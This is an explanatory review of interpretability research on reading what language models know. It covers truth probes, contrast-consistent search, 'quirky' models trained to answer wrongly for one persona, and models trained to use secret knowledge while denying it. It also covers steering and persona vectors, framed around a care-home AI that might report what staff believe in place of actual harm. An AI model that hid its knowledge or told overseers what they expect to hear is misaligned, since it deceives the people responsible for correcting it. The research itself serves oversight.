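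Use is more informative if researchers look at what the model uses the direction for. Changing a direction that represents harm should change the AI's predictions about whether the resident will sleep badly or need a hospital, while changing one that represents staff judgement should mainly affect its predictions about what the reports will contain. This is difficult to test because, as Herrmann and Levinstein stress, researchers don't have a good overall account of how a language model decides what to write. True beliefs improve a model's performance at deceiving as much as at informing, so better performance does not show how the model uses them.

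### Facts about pain and judgements about harm

Some parts of harm are facts that the staff may or may not discover, as this report has assumed so far. Whether a resident with advanced dementia is in pain, for example, does not depend on what anyone thinks. If she is in pain but cannot speak, and the staff take her grimaces for agitation, they are wrong, and so is a probe whose output matches their judgement. Pain also affects her sleep and movement, so representing pain may help an AI predict them.

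Other questions remain open even when everyone knows the facts. Suppose a care home resident asks every evening when her husband, who died years ago, will visit. The carers tell her that he is at work, and she calms down. Her daughter says this is kind, but her son says it wrongs her. A camera in the room would not settle their disagreement. The correct output of a harm probe in such a case depends on what makes something harmful.

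According to moral realists, some moral facts do not depend on what anyone would judge, even with full information. Suppose all the staff of a care home know the effects of tying restless residents to their chairs and still believe it is good care. A realist can say that this harms the residents and that the staff are mistaken. On this view, a probe should target the moral fact, and even fully informed human judgement is only evidence of it. Labels from ideal observers could therefore reflect judgement instead of fact, like the labels in the vault.

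The two kinds of realist would expect an AI to represent different things. If harm is a natural property, such as a loss of health or happiness, it has effects, so an AI may represent it for the same reason that it represents pain. If moral facts have no effects of their own, an AI can predict everything it observes without representing them, though it does need to represent what people think is wrong, because that affects what they do. The moral facts would presumably still depend on the natural ones, so the AI's variables might determine them, but the AI would not need to compute them.

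On a response-dependent view, whether a treatment counts as harm depends on how suitable people would judge it under suitable conditions, much as a joke's funniness depends on whether it would amuse people who understood it. Human judgement is then part of the target, but the human simulator predicts that judgement from the wrong evidence. If $J$ stands for the judgement people would reach, the simulator reports $J(\text{reports and footage})$ instead of $J(\text{what happened})$. The AI therefore still needs direct translation for the facts on which people would base their judgement, including whether the resident was in pain.

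This view makes the target easier to describe, but someone still has to decide whether the judges are the staff, the family or the resident as she was before her illness, and how much time they have to reflect. The conditions must also rule out manipulation, since physical restraint should not count as harmless just because an AI talked people into approving of it. Realists and their opponents would agree about the 15 cases that the staff missed, provided the staff would have called them harm if they had known about them. They could still disagree about the residents tied to their chairs, and uncovering more hidden harm would not show which label to give those cases.

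Christiano and colleagues try to avoid such questions. They require a reporter to answer correctly only when the answer would be clear to someone who understood the situation. People would use those answers to compare futures over, say, the next 24 hours and choose which future version of themselves should make the next decision. For example, they might prefer the version who had eaten to the one who had missed a meal. The chosen version would choose a successor in the same way, and after many steps a much wiser person would judge what the AI should do in the long run. Small errors could accumulate, but Christiano and colleagues point out that people who grow wiser without AI run the same risk.

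They argue that if it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong. That may be reasonable for an AI whose main task is to keep humanity safe while people decide what they want. The argument helps less in a care home, where staff have to answer the widow this evening.

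## Experiments that separate fact from human belief

To test whether a direction tracks a fact or somebody's belief about it, experimenters need cases where the two differ and where they know the fact. Researchers have built such cases from film reviews, sums, statements about cities and models trained to make mistakes. Most of this work studies truth in general rather than a concept such as harm, partly because true and false statements are easy to produce in large numbers. If a probe could detect whether any given statement was true, the care home's staff could apply it to "a resident came to harm last night".

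### Searching for truth without labels

A probe trained on human labels learns the human mistakes in them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the probabilities of a statement and its negation adding up to 1. They expected few other features of a language model to have this property.

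The method starts with yes-or-no questions. The researchers give the model "Are cats mammals?" once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the activations for both. The two texts differ in their last word, and also in that one is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the last word, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. They then train a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, by minimising the average of

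$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+,\,p^-\}^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01.

Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 give the same loss, 0.01, as 0.9 and 0.1, so the probe sorts the answers into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues described a way to identify the true group without labels in principle, but in their tests they used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

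Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. These averages leave out a sixth model, which had already trained on most of the datasets.

They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS stayed accurate on the same model, at 83.8%. This looks like an accurate reading from a model that is giving wrong answers, as a reporter should provide. However, correctly answered questions at the start had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual format rather than from a conflict between the model's knowledge and its answers.

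A simpler method with no consistency condition did nearly as well, answering correctly 70.1% of the time. It takes the difference between the two activation vectors for each question and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is a prominent feature of the activations. But one would also expect this result if both methods found whatever feature was most prominent, and truth happened to be that feature in these datasets.

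### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that this second explanation is often correct. They began with a short proof. Let $h$ be any yes-or-no property of a question, with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. A probe that sets $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$ has a loss of

$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2 = 0$$

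The loss is therefore as low as possible whether $h$ means "the answer is yes" or "the question mentions a banana". The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe could compute their outputs from a real network's activations.

The researchers therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. On ordinary prompts, the methods that use no labels did well at telling whether film reviews were positive or negative. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Two simpler methods now sorted the prompts by the added word, and CCS did so perfectly from many of its 50 random starting points.

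Real data often contains opinions, unlike the randomly inserted word "banana". In the next experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, chosen at random to be positive or negative. The methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. An instruction-tuned version of another model showed the same pattern clearly only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically.

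This looks like the human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could produce the same result without representing Alice's beliefs. The prompt contains the word "positive" or "negative" once in Alice's opinion and once in the answer, so the probe could be detecting whether the two words match.

A third experiment avoided this flaw because Alice had not yet answered the final question, so the probe had no word to match. She sorted texts by topic, and the prompt explained that she always gave the wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. When the text was about a company, nearly half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give. These probes were accurate on other topics, so they had not simply failed. The other methods were mostly right even about companies. The probes that followed Alice may still have been tracking whichever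 answer the prompt made likely, which here was hers.

A logistic regression trained on correct labels worked well throughout. The activations still contained the right answer, and the labels were enough to distinguish it from the word "banana" and the stated opinions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the weakness of CCS in similar terms. CCS removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, their wording, and assumes that the next most prominent one is knowledge.

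Burns suggested that a model may contain only a few features that behave like truth, so people could list them and work out which one is the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs may be consistent. They therefore expect more consistency conditions not to help much.

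### Searching for other concepts by their shape

The idea behind CCS applies to more than truth. In *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape*, Hänni proposes writing down how a set of concepts relate to one another and then searching a model for features that relate in the same way. Philosophers use a similar procedure, called Ramsification, to give meaning to the new terms in a theory. For example, a theory might state that electrons have charge and that electrons cause lightning. "Electron" and "charge" then refer to whatever makes as many of these statements true as possible. This procedure has the same weakness as the dictionaries that make every answer true, because contrived meanings may fit the theory best. Hänni hopes to avoid this by considering only features that a network has learned because they are useful.

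The approach would be most valuable for things that people cannot label, such as an AI's own goals. Nobody knows what number a model assigns to an outcome, if it assigns one at all, so nobody can train an ordinary probe to read it. But utilities have a known shape. If a plan has a 50% chance of leading to outcome $A$ and a 50% chance of leading to $B$, its utility should be

$$u(\text{plan}) = 0.5\,u(A) + 0.5\,u(B)$$

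Researchers could search for a feature that obeys this rule over many gambles. But Hänni notes that the expected value of any quantity obeys it, which is a serious problem. Suppose a plan for the care home is equally likely to harm ten residents, with the staff learning of two, or four residents, with the staff learning of all four. The expected number harmed is 7, and the expected number the staff learn of is 3. Both are averages of the two outcomes, so researchers can't use the rule to distinguish harm from harm the staff learn of, or either of them from the AI's goal.

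Hänni suggests that training or prompting might make the model's utilities more prominent than other quantities. Hänni also proposes looking for conserved quantities, such as energy, in networks that simulate physics, where researchers could check the results against known answers. The team had not run the new experiments when the post appeared.

### Negated statements

Herrmann and Levinstein, who later proposed the four criteria for belief representations, tested truth probes in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2023). According to Farquhar and colleagues, the paper found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth. The paper also found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which were trained with labels, failed on negated versions of their training statements.

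A probe can separate true from false in sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" by detecting whether the city and country match. "The city of Paris is not in France" also contains a matching pair but is false, so a probe that detects matches would misclassify every negated sentence.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple statements about cities, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on similar statements. On negated statements, however, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, which means they ranked the false statements as truer than the true ones. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement. Testing only an early layer would therefore suggest that the model had no general representation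 of truth, while testing only a later one could miss the early layers' failure on negation.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead attribute the failures of earlier probes to the models being probed. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They succeeded on four topics for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and on all six for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained to follow instructions. More capable models seem to represent truth more consistently.

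Bao and colleagues used a lenient test, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. They also chose a single layer for each model. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama this was layer 12 or 13, roughly where Poulis and colleagues found that the model had only partly separated truth from the presence of "not". The choice of layer may therefore explain some of the failures on that model.

Bao and colleagues also tested whether their probes could have created the truth direction. They trained four kinds of probe on the activations of a Llama model with random weights. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The separation between true and false statements therefore comes from what the model learned.

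Negation also helps to separate truth from likely text. True simple sentences tend to be likely ones, as a sentence about Paris is more likely to end in "France" than in "Australia". Adding "not" weakens this link, since "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true but an odd thing to write. Marks and Tegmark, who compiled the statements about cities that Poulis and colleagues used, including the negated ones, had found truth directions that worked across topics and sentence structures. A direction that works on both affirmative and negated statements is unlikely to measure only how well the words go together. However, von Klinski and colleagues showed that a probe can pass ordinary tests and still follow likelihood when likelihood and truth conflict.

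### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately created models that represent the right answer internally but give a wrong one, a case the statements about cities do not cover. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 37 + 15 = 62 and rejects 52. In another task, he judges whether one sentence contradicts another by looking for words such as "not" and "never", a shortcut based on a real pattern in how people had written the examples. The researchers trained eight language models on each of 12 tasks, for a total of 96 quirky models.

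They then trained linear probes on the activations from Alice's prompts, with Alice's answers as labels. Two directions could fit these labels perfectly, one for the correct answer and one for the answer the model is about to give. The correct answer and the model's answer differ in Bob's prompts, which were left out of the training data.

To measure the result, the researchers set a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers from his prompts, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained to predict correct answers from Alice's. They then calculated the share of the gap that a new probe recovered:

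$$\frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The best method recovered 89% of the gap. So the models still represented the correct answer when they were about to give Bob's wrong one, and a probe trained only on Alice's prompts could usually read it. Probes on the middle layers were the most reliable. In later layers, it was harder to predict whether a probe would follow the truth or the model's output.

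In a harder test, the one most relevant to oversight, the researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. For addition, difficulty depended on the size of the smaller number. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so recovering 75% of the gap means an AUROC of about 0.79.

| Method | Trained on | Share of the gap recovered |
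|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| Difference of means on single prompts | Alice's easy questions | 69% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS | All the questions | 15% |

CCS did much worse when trained on all the questions, which is its intended use. This agrees with the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues. Once the data contains a second character with consistent opinions, little steers a method without labels toward the facts rather than those opinions. The results also varied between tasks. The best method recovered 86% of the gap for judging contradictions but only 40% for science questions.

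Mallen and colleagues also tried a method that only warns people when not to trust the model. They recorded how probes at every layer responded to Alice's easy questions, then flagged unusual patterns. The detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95, although it had seen no examples of Bob. For care home staff, knowing which reports to check could be almost as useful as knowing what happened.

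These are the most encouraging results on whether probes trained on easy cases recover the truth on hard ones. But the test is easier than the care home case in two ways. First, Alice is always right, so a probe for "what Alice would say" would score as well as a probe for the truth. An experiment could separate the two if Alice made mistakes on the hard questions and the probe's labels came only from easy ones. Second, the researchers trained each model to give correct answers in Alice's name, even on hard questions. That may have made the correct answers easier to find than they would be in a model rewarded only for satisfying people.

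In 2023, Roger and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the first of these conditions. According to Mallen and colleagues, Roger's team trained probes only on cases where several proxies agreed with the real outcome, then tested whether the probes still predicted the outcome when the proxies were wrong. However, the team did not teach its models the true answers, so a probe could fail because the model never knew them.

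### Other people's beliefs, implanted beliefs and secrets

A probe meant to find facts can mistakenly find what a person believes only if the network represents that belief. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) argues that language models represent both their own beliefs and those of others. Doing so would help them predict text, because characters in stories are often mistaken. For example, if a resident falls while the nurse is out of the room, a model has to track both the fall and the nurse's ignorance of it to predict what she says next.

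Such stories could also supply labels from someone who knows the truth, since an author can invent unnoticed harm. But a story has to mention the harm for the reader to know about it, so a probe might learn to detect only harm that the text describes. That probe wouldn't help with a real report that omits the harm.

*Believe It or Not* implants claims in models that contradict both the facts and what people generally believe, so a probe that classifies these claims as true cannot be tracking either. It seems to track what the model was taught. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to read a model's own beliefs, but it isn't decisive, because a model trained on texts that assert a claim may also learn that people believe it. A human simulator would then classify the claim as true too.

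In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it. The researchers then compared ways of helping an auditor guess the secret, some of which used the models' activations. The most effective methods revealed the secret without using activations, by supplying the beginning of a reply and letting the model continue it. Interpretability may therefore not be the best way to learn what a model knows, at least when the knowledge is easy to put into words.

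Some probes did poorly on hidden beliefs in tests by Cooney and colleagues. Across 31 openly available models, the same probes were better at detecting prompted lies in the more capable models.

### Why predicting text would produce a truth direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why language models would separate true statements from false ones, even though much of the text they learn to predict is false. It suggests that false statements tend to appear near other false statements, so a model that detects one can better predict the next. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat.

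They tested this in a very small transformer, the type of network used in language models. Each training text had four parts, such as "the capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality" and "British". With probability $\rho$ both answers were correct, and otherwise both were random. If there are very many possible answers, a model that works out which kind of text it is reading saves, on average,

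$$-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits when it predicts the last part. That is one bit if half of the texts are true, and about 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even at 99%, the networks learned to separate true texts from false ones.

The smallest version of the network first memorises the usual answer for each subject. When it reads "Paris" after "the capital of France", it combines the memorised answer with the answer in the text, with opposite signs. If they match, they cancel and leave a short vector. If the text gives "Rome" instead, they don't cancel and the vector is longer. The network then rescales all its vectors to the same length, which turns this difference in length into a direction that separates true from false. The rescaling also makes the network more confident about the last answer when the first one matched the memorised answer.

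In this network, "true" means only "usual in the training data". If most of the texts had given Rome as the capital of France, Rome would have cancelled and the network would have treated it as the truth. Ravfogel and colleagues say this themselves, and they similarly describe the truth that probes find in large language models as agreement with most of the training data. A direction of this kind would track what people usually write, rather than the facts or any one person's beliefs. What people usually write matches the facts about capital cities, but not about harm that nobody noticed.

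It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real models. The evidence that falsehoods cluster comes from news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. They marked about 2.1% of events as certainly not having happened, and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. This evidence is indirect, because an article can correctly report that a strike did not take place. Real models may also learn about truth in other ways. For example, a model that has to predict the result of an experiment or the output of a program benefits from getting the facts right, whatever most people write.

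### Common misconceptions

Questions about common misconceptions are a good test of whether a direction tracks what people usually write, because the usual answer is wrong. TruthfulQA is a collection of questions that language models tend to answer with popular myths. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used it to test five models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average activations for the wrong answers from the activations for the right one. They averaged these differences to get a direction, then used it to choose between the possible answers to new questions.

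The models' most probable answers were correct 28.7% to 39.5% of the time, while the answers chosen using the direction were correct 72.1% to 81.2%. So even small models had information that distinguished correct answers from popular ones, but their outputs reflected little of it.

When the researchers subtracted the activations for a question with no answer, instead of those for wrong answers, they got a direction that was more consistent across questions but much less useful. On school science questions, it led Gemma 2B to the right answer 27.6% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the model's own probabilities and 66.5% for the direction based on wrong answers. It tracked whether the text contained an answer, regardless of whether the answer was correct.

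However, the direction that worked on misconceptions came from labelled misconceptions. A direction based on the science questions did not transfer to TruthfulQA, and in two of the smallest models the two directions were almost perpendicular. The researchers therefore needed 50 myths that they already knew were false to find a direction that works on popular myths. People who believed the myths would have labelled them as correct and found a different direction. The correct answers may also share a style, since they often cautiously deny the myth. Ruling this out would require false answers that are just as cautious.

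Methods that use no labels gave less stable results. Farquhar and colleagues found that these methods did poorly on TruthfulQA when Chinchilla received an ordinary prompt, and better when the prompt asked it to interpret each question literally. They argue that such instructions would not affect a method that really detected knowledge.

That conclusion may be too strong. Burns and colleagues had warned that their method works only if the model evaluates whether the text is true, and an instruction could prompt it to do so. Poulis and colleagues found some support for this. When they asked a Llama model whether a statement was correct, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the question, but probes trained on sums transferred better to facts. For sums with two operations, transfer was weak without such an instruction and reached an average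 AUROC of 0.96 with one. A probe's output can therefore depend on whether the prompt leads the model to evaluate whether a statement is true.

### Questions beyond human experts

A direction that separates true from false statements of known facts may be of little use for questions that take work to answer. Poulis and colleagues varied the amount of work while keeping the subject the same. Probes trained on simple statements about cities transferred well to negated statements and to pairs of statements. They did much worse on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. When the prompt asked whether a sum with three operations was correct, even a probe trained on such sums reached only 0.59.

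Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalling facts. The models they tested had at most 9 billion parameters, and they did not check whether these models could answer the harder questions. Some of the probes may therefore have failed because the network did not contain the correct answer. This would still be a problem in practice, since the care home's AI may have all the information that points to neglect but never infer that neglect occurred, because none of its tasks required it to.

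Mallen and colleagues explain that nobody tests these methods on questions that human experts can't answer, because there would be no known correct answers to score the probe against. Researchers instead use questions that experts can answer and withhold the experts' knowledge from the method. For example, they train a probe on easy sums and test it on hard ones.

Somebody knows the answer to every question scored in these experiments, so none of them can separate the truth from what a well-informed person would say. The direction that gave correct answers where popular myths are wrong could represent what experts say about those myths. Such a direction would pass every test so far and fail only on questions where the experts are wrong too.

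A probe could be useful long before anyone resolves this. Mallen and colleagues point out that it need not be more accurate than people, as long as it makes different mistakes. If the staff miss 10% of harmful cases and a probe misses 25%, the two together miss 2.5%, provided their mistakes are independent. A probe that misses everything the staff miss adds nothing, so one that had learned to follow their judgement would be useless to them even if it were more accurate than the first probe.

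Researchers could get somewhat closer to the real problem by recording a probe's readings before anyone knows the answer, then comparing them with later hospital scans and post-mortem examinations. Some of these examinations would reveal harm that every doctor and carer had missed, and a probe that tracked expert opinion instead of actual harm would get those cases wrong. Like surprise medical examinations, this method would not test the probe on harm that never leaves evidence.

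## What steering vectors show about a concept's role

An AI can carry accurate information about harm without using it to make plans. Suppose the care home's AI tracks each resident's sedative dose to reorder medicine. High doses often harm people, so a probe could learn to predict harm from the part of the activations that encodes the dose. The probe might be right most of the time even though the AI never estimates harm.

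Researchers can test whether a network uses a direction by changing the activations along it while the model runs. If the output stays the same, the network probably doesn't use that direction for the task, at least at that layer. A change in the output shows that the direction can affect it, but the meaning of the change is often unclear.

### Adding a direction to the activations

The usual intervention, as *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) writes it, is

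$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the activation vector at some layer, $v$ is a direction scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is the strength, which is negative when the aim is to weaken the concept.

Researchers often get $v$ from contrasting prompts, much as they do for a probe. To find an "evil" direction, *Steering at the Source* (2026) pairs system prompts that tell the model to show malice with others that tell it to be ethical and helpful. The direction is the difference between the model's mean activations under the two sets of prompts.

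The earlier example had two honest replies with activations (1, 0) and (3, 2), and two deceptive replies with activations (1, 2) and (3, 4). The deceptive mean minus the honest mean was (0, 2). Adding this difference to the honest activation (1, 0) gives (1, 2), which is one of the deceptive activations. Subtracting it from the deceptive activation (3, 4) gives (3, 2), one of the honest ones.

Adding the direction from logistic regression, (−1, 1), to (1, 0) gives (0, 1). The earlier probe, with weights (−2, 2), gives both (1, 2) and (0, 1) a score of 2, or a 0.88 probability of deception. But (0, 1) is unlike any of the four replies, so this score doesn't guarantee that the steered model will deceive anyone.

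The two directions differ because the two numbers rise and fall together within each group, perhaps depending on the subject of the reply. Logistic regression subtracts the first number from the second to cancel this shared variation, which helps with detection. But turning an honest reply into a deceptive one on the same subject requires changing only the second number.

The effect also depends on the steering strength. Adding the difference of means five times gives (1, 10), far outside the range of the examples. A real network's later layers have learned to process activations in their usual range, so a strong push can make the text incoherent. A weak push may do nothing. The raw value of $\alpha$ is a poor guide to which will happen, because activations are much larger in some models than in others. *Playing Devil's Advocate* uses strengths of 2,000 on a Gemma model and 200 on a Qwen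 model.

A fairer way to compare directions is to fix how much they disturb the model on unrelated text. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measure this with

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $N$ is a set of neutral sentences, $p_0$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token, and $p_T$ gives the probabilities under steering. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if steering leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the model gives two words equal chances and steering shifts them to 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.02. A shift to 90% and 10% gives about 0.51. At a fixed $K$, no direction can win just by disturbing the model more.

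### Directions for reading and directions for steering

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) combined reading and steering in one approach to AI transparency and applied it to honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), describes how researchers first locate a concept with contrasting inputs, then use what they found to change the model's behaviour. Both steps often use the same direction.

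Sadeghi and Becker tested whether one direction is best for both. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using a family of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma_W$ describes how the activations vary within each group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The number $\lambda$ controls how much that variation affects the direction. In the two-number example, the formula gives a direction proportional to (−1, 1 + λ), which is the logistic regression direction when $\lambda$ is near zero and the difference of means when $\lambda$ is very large.

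In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for detection was nearer the first end, and the best direction for steering was nearer the second. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means at the same $K$. A care home that chose its steering vector by how well the vector detected harm could therefore end up with one that steers poorly.

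The result for sentiment was less clear. The best probes steered about as well as the difference of means, and directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better. But that advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for probing and steering. They also calculated their directions from a formula, so the results may not apply exactly to trained probes.

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that detect a concept well can also be poor at steering. In *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute this. When they used labelled data to select and name the features, SAEs came close to the benchmark's reference method, which fine-tunes the model with a small set of extra weights. So some SAE features steer well, but finding them may require labels. A 2025 study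 by Arad and colleagues suggests why. The features that detected a concept in the input were almost entirely different from those that controlled it in the output.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues published work from Anthropic on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. It generates contrasting examples automatically and takes the difference of means. People can use the vector to monitor the trait, or subtract the vector to suppress the trait.

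Developers can also add a trait's steering vector during fine-tuning, which is called preventative steering. If the vector already supplies the trait, the model's weights don't have to shift as far toward it to fit the training data. The developers remove the vector before using the model. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning two Qwen models and a Llama model on examples of sycophancy or hallucination.

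The hallucination vector affected refusals more than it affected hallucination. At the highest strength, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark fell from 61% to 22% for Llama, from 72% to 4% for the smaller Qwen model, and from 91% to 6% for the larger one. The models' hallucination scores stayed at 70% or above. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only that test and hallucination would have missed the effect on refusals.

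As a partial explanation, Tang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the hallucination examples seems to have made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests, and that steering may have counteracted this. The increase in refusals was a welcome side effect, but steering against sycophancy raised Llama's attack success rate from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

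The researchers also subtracted the vectors from the original models while they ran. This brought both traits below 6% in every model, and the answers usually remained coherent. But steering Llama against hallucination reduced its coherence score to 40%, which makes its low hallucination score hard to interpret.

Different directions can also produce the same change in behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* reports that ready-made vectors for roles reduce sycophancy about as well as a vector made specifically for it. Each role vector is the difference between the model's activations when it plays a role and when it acts as its usual assistant. If steering towards a critical role makes a model less sycophantic, the change could come from a more argumentative character, without the model having a separate setting for sycophancy. The researchers also steered with ten random vectors at the same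 strength, which tests whether any push of that size would have a similar effect.

### Steering one feature can shift others

Hallucination and refusal may be related in ways that nobody understands, so a simpler test uses concepts that people can define and label exactly. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences labeled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) and topic (news, science, fantasy or something else). They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of two small models.

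The SAEs separated the concepts well by the usual measures. Most features responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features. The researchers then set the feature that correlated best with each concept to five times its highest normal value and used probes on the final layer to measure the effect on every concept.

Each feature's score was its effect on the intended concept divided by the sum of its effects on the other concepts. Average scores for different SAEs ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so the side effects usually added up to more than the intended effect. Because the sum includes seven or more side effects, each could still be smaller than the intended effect. Some features were much more selective than average, but the usual measures had not predicted how widespread the side effects would be.

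Steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. For example, suppose one feature raises a score for "science" by 2 and a score for "positive" by 1, while another raises them by 0.5 and 2. Together they raise "science" by 2.5 and "positive" by 3. The combined effect is predictable, but neither feature alone can change just one of the scores.

The sentences were simpler than ordinary text, so the experiment does not show how often steering has side effects in practice. But a care home AI's concept of harm is probably no easier to isolate than the past tense. Steering towards "harm" might also shift the AI's representations of pain, blame, old age and legal risk.

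### Concepts that a model reasons with

In a more precise intervention, researchers replace one concept with another and check whether the model's conclusions fit the replacement. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), mostly on the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The title refers to a theory of consciousness in which a small part of the brain's information is available for speech, reasoning and action, but the researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences.

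The researchers first estimated how a small change in the activations affects the chance that the model will produce each token, now or later in the text. They averaged these estimates over a thousand texts to get one direction per token at each layer. These directions pick out concepts that the model is generally ready to put into words, whether or not it does so in a particular case. The researchers could then swap two concepts. If the activations contain 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap leaves 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and changes nothing outside those two directions.

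The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" doesn't mention a spider, but "spider" appeared in the model's middle layers. Exchanging its direction for another concept's changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, such exchanges produced the right new answer 70% of the time on Sonnet. The researchers also checked whether the "spider" direction simply contained some of the answer "8". Exchanging the middle step took effect at earlier layers than exchanging the answer, which suggests that the model worked out the animal first and then used it to find the number of legs.

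The researchers also made ordinary difference-of-means probes for the middle steps and split each into a part built from the token directions and a remainder. The token-direction part usually accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers held the concept's token directions fixed, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through those directions. Much of what a probe detects may therefore have little direct influence on the answer.

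Whether the model uses a concept also depends on the task. The researchers gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and tested it on four tasks. "Spanish" was readable in the activations in all four, but exchanging it for "French" changed the results of only two. After the exchange, the model said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still tell that someone had inserted a French sentence.

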